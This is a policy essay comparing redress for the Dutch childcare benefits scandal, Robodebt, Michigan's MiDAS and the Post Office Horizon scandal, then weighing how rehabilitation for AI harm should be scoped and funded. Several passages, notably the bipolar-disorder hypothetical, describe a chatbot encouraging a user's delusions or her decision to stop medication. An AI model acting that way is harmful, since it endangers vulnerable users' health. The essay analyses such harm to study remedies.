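Broad support is the part of the Dutch operation closest to rehabilitation. Victims, their children and recognised former partners can ask their municipality for help with finance, housing, health, family and work. An adviser draws up a plan with them, which might combine a budget coach, therapy and training for a new job. Municipalities had drawn up 23,675 plans by the end of 2024, some covering several members of a family.

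Victims who had moved abroad can get similar help from a separate team, which had registered 1,656 families in 45 countries by the end of 2025. The team also pays reasonable travel and moving costs for those who want to return to the Netherlands, and 185 parents or families had returned.

Ordinary support was not enough for families with many problems at once. A public-interest institute, the IPW, has made and carried out special plans for about 2,145 severely affected parents. In 2025 the government also began a more intensive approach, with one plan for the whole household. It had reached only about 60 families by the end of the year. Palmen expects some of these families to need help for years.

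Mental health care came late. More than five years after promising the €30,000, the government was still preparing a national centre to advise victims on psychological help and refer them to it.

It has also been unclear what families can ask for. In October 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps, deadlines and available help, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026). The government also wants people to apply for broad support by 1 September 2027. A deadline makes the operation easier to finish, but it could exclude people who become ill later or are not yet ready to ask the state for help.

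#### Cost, backlog and satisfaction

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Spending to the end of 2025 | €6.9 billion |
| Of which the €30,000 payments and full assessments | just over €1.7 billion |
| Expected total | up to €11.6 billion |
| Objections still open at the end of 2025 | 8,703 |
| Court-ordered deadlines that the agency missed | 14,083 of 17,937 |
| Penalties paid to parents for late decisions | more than €59 million |
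| Average satisfaction with the full assessment | 7.1 out of 10 |

The government hoped to finish compensating everyone by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that it would probably miss this target and that each extra year would cost about €200 million. SGH was closing about 300 cases a month but needed to close at least 675.

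In the third quarter of 2025, 71% of the parents surveyed gave the full assessment at least 7 out of 10, and they rated their case handlers 8.2 on average. But these figures cover only the assessment stage. Among parents who had objected to a decision, only a minority felt that the outcome did justice to their situation.

The finance committee also asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives. The government said it could not give a number. After €6.9 billion, this is a serious gap, because helping families move on is one of the operation's stated aims. A broad evaluation is due at the end of 2027.

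### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt used simple arithmetic to find people the Australian government believed it had overpaid. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had correctly reported earning nothing. If she could not explain the difference, the agency demanded money back.

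Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019. Beach (2026), the judge who later approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government took money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Many victims became distressed or ill, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

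#### The 2020 settlement

Victims brought a class action in November 2019, and the government agreed to settle it a year later. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, which would have come to less than A$300 each if divided equally among everyone from whom the government had collected money. Refunds and cancelled debts made up most of the A$1.2 billion that the settlement was widely described as being worth.

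A court approved the settlement in 2021, although 680 people had objected. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021), the judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

#### The Royal Commission

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and question witnesses, reported in July 2023. It found that officials had received warnings about the scheme's legality before it began. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, did not recommend a general compensation scheme. She reasoned that people's circumstances varied too much for a single set of criteria and that assessing each person would be extremely expensive. She thought the money would be better spent on raising welfare benefits.

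Her point about cost is fair, as the Dutch figures show. But higher benefits would go mostly to people Robodebt had not harmed, and would not help victims who no longer claimed them.

The commission still helped victims get compensation by publishing thousands of documents their lawyers had not seen. Two victims used these to challenge the first settlement. They argued that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, which would amount to misfeasance in public office (a deliberate or reckless abuse of public power).

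#### The 2025 settlement

In September 2025 the government signed a new settlement, which provides up to A$475 million more in compensation. The court approved it in June 2026. Eligible victims can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment:

- **Fixed payment:** A$1,750 for most people who repaid money they did not owe, without further evidence. Others receive A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them a loss.
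- **Individual assessment:** financial losses, up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, up to A$20,000 for some other non-financial harm, and extra damages for especially bad treatment.

Someone who had a close personal relationship with a victim can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the victim's death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

The settlement does not provide treatment or counselling. A victim could claim the cost of past therapy as a financial loss and spend the award on more therapy. A$50,000 might pay for several years of weekly sessions, but the cap leaves little for someone who is ill for decades.

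Unlike in the first settlement, victims had to register to receive anything. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, which the court later relaxed for some latecomers. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered. Even if all of them qualify, they are fewer than a third of the people the government wrongly pursued. A A$35 million payment to the company that funded the lawsuit leaves an average of about A$3,500 per registrant. Any money left over goes back to the government.

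Administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and to finish the individual ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after Robodebt ended. Beach wrote that the suffering was continuing and that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for it.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud in unemployment benefits. It compared claims with employers' records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread wages evenly over weeks in which a person had not worked. It then sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used. If a person did not answer within ten days, the system could determine that they had committed fraud without human involvement.

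The agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. It seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money, and some people went bankrupt.

Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its cases. It reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone. An earlier review of a smaller group had found an error rate of 93%. The state also reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had taken some part. Human involvement may have reduced the errors, though the two groups of cases may also have differed. Even so, an error rate of 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud.

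Michigan refunded about $21 million, but this restitution did not compensate anyone for a lost home or a ruined credit record. Victims had sued in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, but the state argued that they could not claim damages from it for violating its constitution.

In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three. The court held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to the legislature or the law already provides an adequate remedy. The victims could therefore sue the state for taking their property without a fair procedure.

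Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, before lawyers' fees, to people it had wrongly taken money from. The case had taken seven years, largely because the two sides were arguing over whether the victims could sue. The settlement provided no counselling, debt advice or help finding work.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. It contained errors that made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office told the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran these branches, to make up the shortfalls from their own money, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts presumed that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence that they did not, and few subpostmasters could obtain such evidence.

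More than 900 people were convicted, and thousands more lost money, their businesses or their reputations. In July 2025, a public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal and that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress.

#### Four schemes

In 2019 the Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. Legal and funding costs took most of the money, leaving little more than £20,000 for each claimant. The government and the Post Office later set up several schemes, partly to correct this:

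| Scheme | For whom | Fixed offer |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People without convictions who had not joined the lawsuit | £75,000 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | People without convictions who had joined the lawsuit | £75,000 |
| Overturned Convictions scheme | People whose convictions a court had overturned | £600,000 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions Parliament quashed in 2024 | £600,000 |

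Claimants can reject the fixed offer and ask for an individual assessment. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute, a highly unusual step that both gave people restitution and cleared their names without each of them having to appeal.

By June 2025 the government and the Post Office had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 people. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything.

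#### The inquiry's findings on redress

The inquiry found that the Post Office and the government had too often been needlessly adversarial and made low first offers, which reduced the amounts people eventually accepted. Ministers had promised "full and fair" redress without saying clearly what that meant. The inquiry asked them to define the phrase publicly and apply the same meaning in every scheme.

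It also found that people in the Shortfall Scheme needed legal advice before choosing between a fixed £75,000 and an assessment of their claim, and recommended that the government pay for it. Without advice, someone with a claim worth £300,000 might accept the fixed sum because it came quickly.

Two of the inquiry's recommendations went beyond payments to the subpostmasters. It recommended a scheme for close relatives of those who had suffered most. Some of these relatives had seen a parent go to prison or a marriage break down. It also asked the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu to report on a programme of restorative justice, in which those responsible meet the people they harmed, listen to them and try to repair some of the damage.

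The government accepted most of the recommendations in October 2025. It agreed to pay for legal advice and to compensate close relatives who had themselves suffered personal injury, including psychological distress. Relatives whose childhood or marriage was damaged by the scandal don't qualify without such an injury. The three organisations also began work on restorative justice with the Restorative Justice Council, a charity. The government agreed only to consider the inquiry's recommendation for a permanent public body to run future redress schemes.

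### Money and services

| Case | Money | Services | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | At least €30,000, more for proven losses, and debt relief | Help with finance, housing, health, family and work | Up to €10,000 for each child; €10,000 for some former partners |
| Australia | Refunds, then a fixed sum or individual assessment | None in the settlements | Only after a death, and with a psychiatric illness |
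| Michigan | Refunds, then a share of $20 million | None in the settlement | None |
| Britain | Fixed sums or individual assessment | Mainly legal advice; restorative justice in preparation | Planned for close relatives with a personal injury |

The Dutch government offered services because it wanted to help families recover. The Australian and Michigan payments came from lawsuits, which governments, like other defendants, usually prefer to settle by paying money.

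Services are harder to deliver fairly. A municipality with a long waiting list for therapy cannot offer a victim much, even if her plan is good. Palmen reports that many Dutch victims also need help to get through the application process because of poor digital skills, mental illness, low literacy or language barriers. One project writes factual accounts of victims' cases for them and had completed 306 by the end of 2025.

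Money reached far more people than individual support did. In the Netherlands, paying a fixed sum to 115,368 children was much easier than finding out what each needed. But a 19-year-old who left school early may benefit more from a training place and someone to help her keep it than from €10,000. The Dutch scheme offers both money and this kind of support, and the published figures do not show which helps more.

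### What delay did to claimants

Some people died before they received anything. By the end of 2025, the Dutch scheme for relatives covered 541 applicants who had died, and 305 of their 1,162 surviving relatives had a final decision. Many subpostmasters also died while waiting. Their families can inherit the money, but an apology or therapy can no longer help the person who was harmed.

Waiting also makes a claim harder to prove. A subpostmaster who lost her shop in 2003 may no longer have her accounts or medical records, and the Post Office may have destroyed its own records. The Dutch formula partly avoids this problem because it uses only the amount the parent lost and how long the problems lasted. The €500 for each half-year continues until the agency decides, which compensates parents for some of the delay. This makes no difference to most parents, because the €30,000 minimum is higher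 than what the formula gives them.

Penalties did little to speed up the Dutch agency. Parents can claim a payment when it misses a legal deadline, and courts can set a new deadline with a further penalty. The agency missed almost four out of five of those court deadlines. Staff also had to handle more than 50,000 notices of late decisions, which took time they could have spent making the decisions.

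Faster payment also has risks. The first Robodebt settlement took only a year to negotiate, but the victims' lawyers had not seen the most damaging documents. The later settlement provided more than four times as much compensation. In the Netherlands, the €30,000 payment reached many families quickly, but its size probably encouraged people with weak claims to apply. Checking the applications delayed help for those who had lost the most.

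Interim payments can reduce this conflict. In Britain, people whose convictions Parliament quashed can receive £200,000 soon after proving they qualify, and still have their full losses assessed. They can then pay for treatment or clear debts while they gather evidence, and are under less pressure to accept a low final offer.

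## How far should rehabilitation for AI harm extend, and who should pay?

No law gives people harmed by AI a general right to rehabilitation, so legislators who wanted to create one would have to decide how far it should go. They would face five choices:

| Choice | Narrow answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms qualify | Physical injury and diagnosed mental illness | Also lost money, reputation or opportunities |
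| Who qualifies | The injured person | Also relatives, or a whole community |
| Which services | Medical treatment | Also debt advice, legal help and job training |
| For how long | A fixed number of sessions or years | Until the person recovers |
| How closely the need must be linked to the AI system | The system was the main cause | The system contributed |

A law can define causation broadly but cover few types of harm. The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* applies even if a self-driving vehicle only partly caused an accident, but it covers only death, injury and property damage.

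Courts may also limit how narrow a scheme can be. In *Court of Justice interprets EU rules on providing compensation for victims*, Bion reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on state compensation for violent crime. The court held that a country may not automatically exclude some relatives of a homicide victim just because the victim had other relatives. The country must consider, for example, whether the relatives it would exclude depended on the victim financially.

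### Is money enough?

One position is that full compensation is enough and people should buy their own care. They can choose their therapist, or decide that moving to another town would help more than therapy. This especially suits the mortgage applicant, because a payment can restore the money she lost.

Compensation suits illness less well. Someone recovering from psychosis may be unable to find a specialist and negotiate a price, and money does not shorten a waiting list if there are too few therapists. The mother whose benefit the welfare agency stopped might need a therapist, a debt adviser and a new job, and would have to organise all three while depressed. Compensation also tends to arrive years after people need the help.

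These are mainly problems of timing and organisation. An early payment and a case manager to arrange services would solve many of them without requiring the agency or a company to provide care itself.

### Should care follow need?

A second position is that people harmed by AI should receive whatever care they need for as long as they need it, as the UN Committee against Torture requires for torture victims. The care could then change as they recover or relapse.

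But need does not explain why one person should have a special right to care and another should not. Suppose the mother's neighbour becomes equally depressed after a divorce. If need alone matters, both should get the same treatment from the public health system, and there is no reason for a separate scheme for AI harm. Torture victims have a stronger claim because the wrong done to them was grave and the state took part in it, and most AI cases lack at least one of these features. Need is therefore a poor test of who qualifies for special care, though it is a good measure of how much care those people should get.

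### Only for grave harm?

A third position is to reserve rehabilitation for grave harm, because therapists and case managers are scarce. The Dutch government offered help widely after the childcare benefits scandal, and the most severely affected families still waited years.

Legislators would have to decide whether to judge the gravity of harm by the scale of the event or by the injury to each person. An Illinois bill on AI liability defines "critical harms" to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). That definition may suit a law about disasters, but it would be a bad test for rehabilitation, because a man who spends a year in hospital is equally ill whether a chatbot harmed him alone or with 99 others.

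A threshold based on the person's condition is fairer but can delay help until the harm is severe. If the mother sees a debt adviser in the second month, she may keep her home. A scheme could offer everyone with a plausible claim an assessment and a few hours of advice, and reserve long-term care for serious cases.

### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, start from groups and past injustice instead of individual injuries. They criticise "fair machine learning", a field that tries to make models fairer mathematically. Its methods include ignoring traits such as sex, equalising error rates between groups, and making a given score mean the same risk for everyone. They argue that these methods fail because they assume people already compete on equal terms.

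Davis and colleagues give the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The tool was not supposed to consider gender, but it learned from ten years of employment data that came mostly from men. It gave lower scores to applicants who had attended a women's college or belonged to women's organisations, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative tool would consider gender openly and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. In criminal justice, they suggest that software could require a higher risk score before it classes a Black defendant as likely to reoffend, to offset the effects of over-policing. They would rather not use a system at all if it cannot serve such aims.

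*Algorithmic Reparation* takes the broadest position on who qualifies and how closely the harm must be linked to an AI system. Legal reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. The paper rejects that requirement because discrimination often works through many institutions at once, so nobody can trace a particular loss to one wrongdoer.

The proposal offers much less to people who have already been harmed. A woman whom Amazon's tool ranked low in 2015 gains nothing when a different woman receives a higher score today. The article's closest example of rehabilitation is the work of Data for Black Lives, an activist network that was reportedly training former prisoners in data science so they could help reform the justice system.

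Changing scores also puts part of the burden on other applicants, who may have done nothing wrong, and it may be illegal. Since 1991, US federal law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test results by race or sex. Davis and colleagues acknowledge such legal barriers, but reply that no scoring system is neutral, because each one makes existing inequality better, worse or more entrenched. Their argument is a good reason to examine how a system affects different groups, but it doesn't show that changing individual scores is the best response. A company could instead pay for training or scholarships for the people it disadvantaged.

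*The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) develops the idea into a broader case for replacing fairness with repair and redress in areas such as healthcare, housing and education. Supporters still have to define reparations, a term that *Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023) describes as philosophically contested.

### Moral repair

British authorities used an algorithm to help set school grades in 2020, when the pandemic had prevented exams. The algorithm also affected students in Bangladesh who were taking British qualifications. After protests, the exam boards withdrew the grades and the students' results improved, but the students still felt a "deep sense of injustice". Many had blamed their teachers, who resented the boards for using them as "human shields". Ehsan and colleagues, who studied the case, call such lasting effects an "algorithmic imprint".

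Wong and Rieder (2025), in *After Harm*, use this case to argue that withdrawing a system, reversing its decisions and paying compensation are not always enough. They propose "moral repair", an idea they take from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, which involves six tasks:

- identifying those responsible and holding them to account
- acknowledging the harm and addressing it
- reaffirming the moral standards that the wrong called into question
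- restoring trust that people will respect those standards
- giving people reason to hope that this trust is justified
- reconnecting the wrongdoers and the people they harmed, where possible.

The exam boards could have listened to students and teachers, publicly accepted responsibility, apologised and promised not to repeat the mistake. If no individual or company is clearly to blame, Wong and Rieder want the community to support the victims. They cite Walker's warning that ignoring victims inflicts a "second injury".

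The Dutch parents' preference for the foundation that listens to them suggests that many people do want acknowledgment. It is less obvious that a company can repair a moral relationship. *Moral Repair* (Vives-Gabriel, Van Lent and Wettstein, 2023) notes that business ethicists have argued since the 1980s that firms can form such relationships and bear moral responsibility.

Statements also cost much less than care, and Xiao and colleagues found that statements by those responsible were far more common than compensation. A statement alone achieves neither restorative justice nor transformative justice, which tries to change the conditions that allowed the harm. Wong and Rieder avoid this weakness by treating apologies as a supplement to compensation.

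Their emphasis on trust is harder to accept as a rule for every case. The man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced may be safer if he never trusts a chatbot again. The company should have to show that its product is safer than it was before anyone encourages him to use it again.

Companies may also avoid apologising for fear that a court will treat the apology as an admission of fault. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of treatment or other redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. A similar rule elsewhere could make it easier for a chatbot company to pay for therapy before a court decides who was at fault.

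### Why should an algorithm's victim get more than a clerk's?

Suppose a welfare clerk misreads another mother's file and wrongly accuses her of fraud. She loses the same benefit and develops the same depression as the mother the model flagged. It would be hard to justify giving one therapy and job training and the other only a refund.

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report to the European Commission by its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, argues that victims of new technology should not receive less compensation than victims of comparable human conduct. In its example, a surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. If the hospital would be liable for the same mistake by a surgeon, the patient should be compensated for the robot's mistake too. This principle gives no reason to treat people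 harmed by AI more generously than people harmed by humans.

Supporters of special help for AI victims can give three replies:

- **Scale:** a model can repeat one error in thousands of files. This makes it worthwhile to set up a scheme with trained case managers, but it does not increase what any one mother needs. A bad rule that clerks apply can do as much damage, as the Dutch recovery rules did.
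- **Opacity:** a clerk can usually explain what happened, while nobody may be able to explain a model's output. This is a reason to make proof easier for the model's victim, not to give her more care once she has proved her case.
- **State responsibility:** the agency chose to use the model on people who could not refuse. But it also chose, trained and supervised the clerk.

These replies justify easier access to help, but not better help. A scheme for all victims of large-scale wrongful accusations by public agencies would be fairer than one for victims of AI alone. It would also avoid disputes over whether a system counts as AI and could cover cases like the Post Office scandal, which did not involve AI.

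The comparison is harder for chatbots because it is unclear which human to compare them with. A therapist who encouraged a patient's delusions for weeks could be liable for negligence, but a friend who did so usually would not be. A company that sells a chatbot as emotional support invites comparison with a therapist. A general chatbot falls in between. The company behind it does not promise treatment, but unlike a friend, the chatbot is a commercial product that the company can test and change.

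### When the user was already ill

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has been stable for three years, on treatment that costs €1,200 a year. She talks to a chatbot every night for two months, and it supports her growing belief that she no longer needs her medication. She stops taking it, has a manic episode and spends five weeks in hospital. Afterwards she needs outpatient care costing €7,200 a year, and she takes three years to return to her earlier condition. Her psychiatrist estimates a 30% chance that she would have had the same episode without the chatbot.

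The result depends on how the law treats this uncertainty and her earlier illness. For outpatient care alone:

| Approach | What she receives |
|---|---|
| She must prove the cause with near certainty | Nothing |
| The chatbot's share is reduced by the 30% chance of the same episode | €12,600 |
| The chatbot was more likely than not the cause, so the company pays all the extra cost | €18,000 |
| Care follows need | Services worth €21,600, and more if recovery takes longer |

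The extra cost is €6,000 a year, or €18,000 over three years, and 70% of that is €12,600.

The Expert Group would generally require an injured person to prove what caused her harm, but would let a court ease that burden. Relevant factors include how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm, whether it had a known defect, and how well anyone can reconstruct what happened. If the company failed to keep appropriate records, or refused her reasonable access to them, the court would presume that the facts those records should have helped her prove are true.

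The company might argue that she caused the episode herself by stopping her medication. Under the Expert Group's approach, a court should judge her contribution to the harm by the same factors that make the company liable, such as fault or control over the risk. She did not choose her illness, and the chatbot encouraged the decision that led to the episode. The company would have a much stronger case for paying less if the chatbot had repeatedly urged her to speak to her psychiatrist and she had ignored it.

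Proportional payment is hard to apply to care, because a psychiatrist cannot treat only 70% of a manic episode. It would be better to give the patient all the care she needs and divide the bill. The health system could keep paying the €1,200 a year that her treatment already cost, and the company could pay some or all of the rest. The company's responsibility would end when she returned to her earlier condition, since it did not cause the underlying disorder. If she later relapsed, the cause would again be in question, so the law might presume for a limited period, such as two years, that a relapse was linked to the original harm.

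### Who should pay?

The payer affects both how quickly the injured person gets help and how hard companies try to prevent the next injury.

#### The liable company

The Expert Group recommended strict liability for operators of some technologies that can typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. Under its proposal, the cost should fall on whoever has most control over the risk and benefits from the operation. That may be the company running the system remotely rather than the device's owner.

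Liability encourages prevention only if injured people claim compensation. Suppose a safeguard costs a chatbot company €2 million a year and prevents 50 injuries that would each cost €100,000. The safeguard is worthwhile because it prevents €5 million of harm. But if only one victim in five obtains compensation, it saves the company €1 million, and leaving it out is cheaper. Rules that make claims easier can therefore improve safety as well as victims' access to care.

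American proposals differ on how much liability companies should bear. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills. The first, presented by Tsalidis (2026) in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute (2026) compares developing these systems to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. The second, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would ensure that state product liability law applies to AI, on the grounds that developers control the design. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Congress remains divided over whether technology companies owe users a duty of care.

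The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would instead limit developers' liability for critical harms if they did not act intentionally or recklessly and published safety and transparency reports. The reports could help regulators notice a danger, but a careless developer would have less reason to fix it.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) doubts that such exchanges are wise while methods for testing and auditing AI are still immature. He suggests narrower protection, such as a cap on damages, or immunity only from claims by customers who chose to use the product. The second option would still let a bystander sue if an AI agent harmed them.

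#### Compulsory insurance

A company may be unable to pay for decades of care, or may disappear before the care ends. The Expert Group therefore considered compulsory insurance suitable where harm is likely to be frequent or severe and operators could not compensate everyone themselves.

Under section 2 of the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that the insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. The payment may be lower if the pedestrian's own negligence contributed to the accident.

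Having an insurer pay first gets money to the injured person quickly and leaves the dispute about software to two companies that can afford experts. Insurers also have a reason to pay for early treatment, because someone who returns to work sooner loses less income. British insurers and claimants' lawyers already have a voluntary code for arranging rehabilitation before a claim is settled.

Insurance encourages prevention if safer companies pay lower premiums. If everyone pays the same, a company has less reason to spend money on safety once it is insured, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers need data on past injuries to set accurate premiums, and there is little such data for chatbots. The Expert Group warned that compulsory insurance effectively bans a technology if no insurer will cover it. Governments could cap liability or accept other financial guarantees to avoid this,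 but a cap could leave the most seriously injured people without enough money for care.

The rule for vehicles would also be hard to copy for chatbots. It is usually clear that a car hit someone, and when, but the woman with bipolar disorder would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to her episode. An insurer could therefore dispute her claim for as long as the company could.

#### An industry levy

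A levy spreads the cost across a whole industry. The main American model is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel. A tax on each vaccine dose funds it. Claimants do not have to prove that a manufacturer was at fault, and compensation can cover costs such as rehabilitation, counselling and job training.

Vaccine injuries are easier to list than AI injuries. Doctors can often specify which reactions a vaccine may cause and how soon they appear. AI agents can cause anything from an unauthorised purchase to the collapse of a business, and nobody yet knows how often. Without that information, a fund could charge too little and run out of money, or charge so much that it discourages useful products. Haykel recommends starting with small trials and a national system for reporting AI incidents. One such trial could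 be a fund that covers unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount.

A voluntary fund would also give safer companies a reason to leave. Suppose three companies cause €1 million, €2 million and €9 million of harm a year, and each pays the average of €4 million. The two safer companies would save money by leaving. The most dangerous one would then have to pay for all its own harm or leave too. A compulsory levy prevents this, but at a flat rate the two safer companies would pay for much of the harm the third one causes. Charging each company according to the harm it has caused in the past would restore some of the incentive to prevent harm.

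#### The state

In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) proposes public no-fault compensation for harm from AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under official supervision and with some rules relaxed. The injured person may struggle to prove fault if the regulator approved the company's conduct. Tran argues that the state should share the cost because it designs and supervises the experiment. Public compensation would also spare small companies, especially in poorer countries, from costs they could not afford.

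At present, the companies normally bear this risk. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran notes that the EU makes providers liable for damage to others during sandbox tests, while Utah expressly excludes liability for the state. Governments can act quickly when they see a need. For example, the number of countries with no-fault schemes for COVID-19 vaccine injuries grew from 28 to more than 130 in about two years.

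The comparison with vaccines is reasonable for a public hospital testing a diagnostic tool, because the public shares the benefit. It is much weaker for a companion chatbot sold for profit. If taxpayers pay for the injuries while the company keeps the revenue, the company has less reason to make the product safe. Tran responds that deterrence and redress are separate aims, so other penalties could still discourage carelessness. That is true in principle, but regulators would have to impose those penalties often enough to deter companies. Tran leaves open whether the scheme should supplement lawsuits or replace them.

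The Expert Group gave the state a smaller role. It saw no need for new general funds if liability rules work properly, but recommended funds for harm from uninsured or unidentified technology. It also suggested that people seriously injured by hackers could receive the same compensation as victims of violent crime. In the EU, that compensation could not be purely symbolic. eucrim's *CJEU Strengthens Protection of Crime Victims by Requiring Compensation for Non-Material Harm* reports a 2025 ruling that state compensation for violent crime cannot categorically exclude pain and suffering, though it need not match full civil damages.

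In the mother's case, the state both caused the harm and pays for it. If the finance ministry pays for her care, the welfare agency that used the faulty model pays nothing and has little financial reason to test the next one. Charging the agency would give it a reason, but could reduce the money available for other families. A better option may be to pay from the central budget and publish the cost of each agency's errors, so that parliament can hold the agency's managers to account.

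#### Paying first and recovering the money later

The choice of payer does not have to be final. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund compensates victims when the polluter cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Haykel suggests a similar arrangement for AI agents. With such a fund, the woman with bipolar disorder could begin treatment within weeks, while the fund and the chatbot company were still disputing the 30%.

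This preserves the company's incentive to prevent harm only if the fund actually pursues the company for the money. An insurer has a commercial reason to do so because it wants its own money back. A public fund may be more reluctant, especially if the government is trying to attract the company's investment. Legislators could require the fund to seek recovery whenever it has a reasonable case, and to publish how much it has paid out and recovered for each company.
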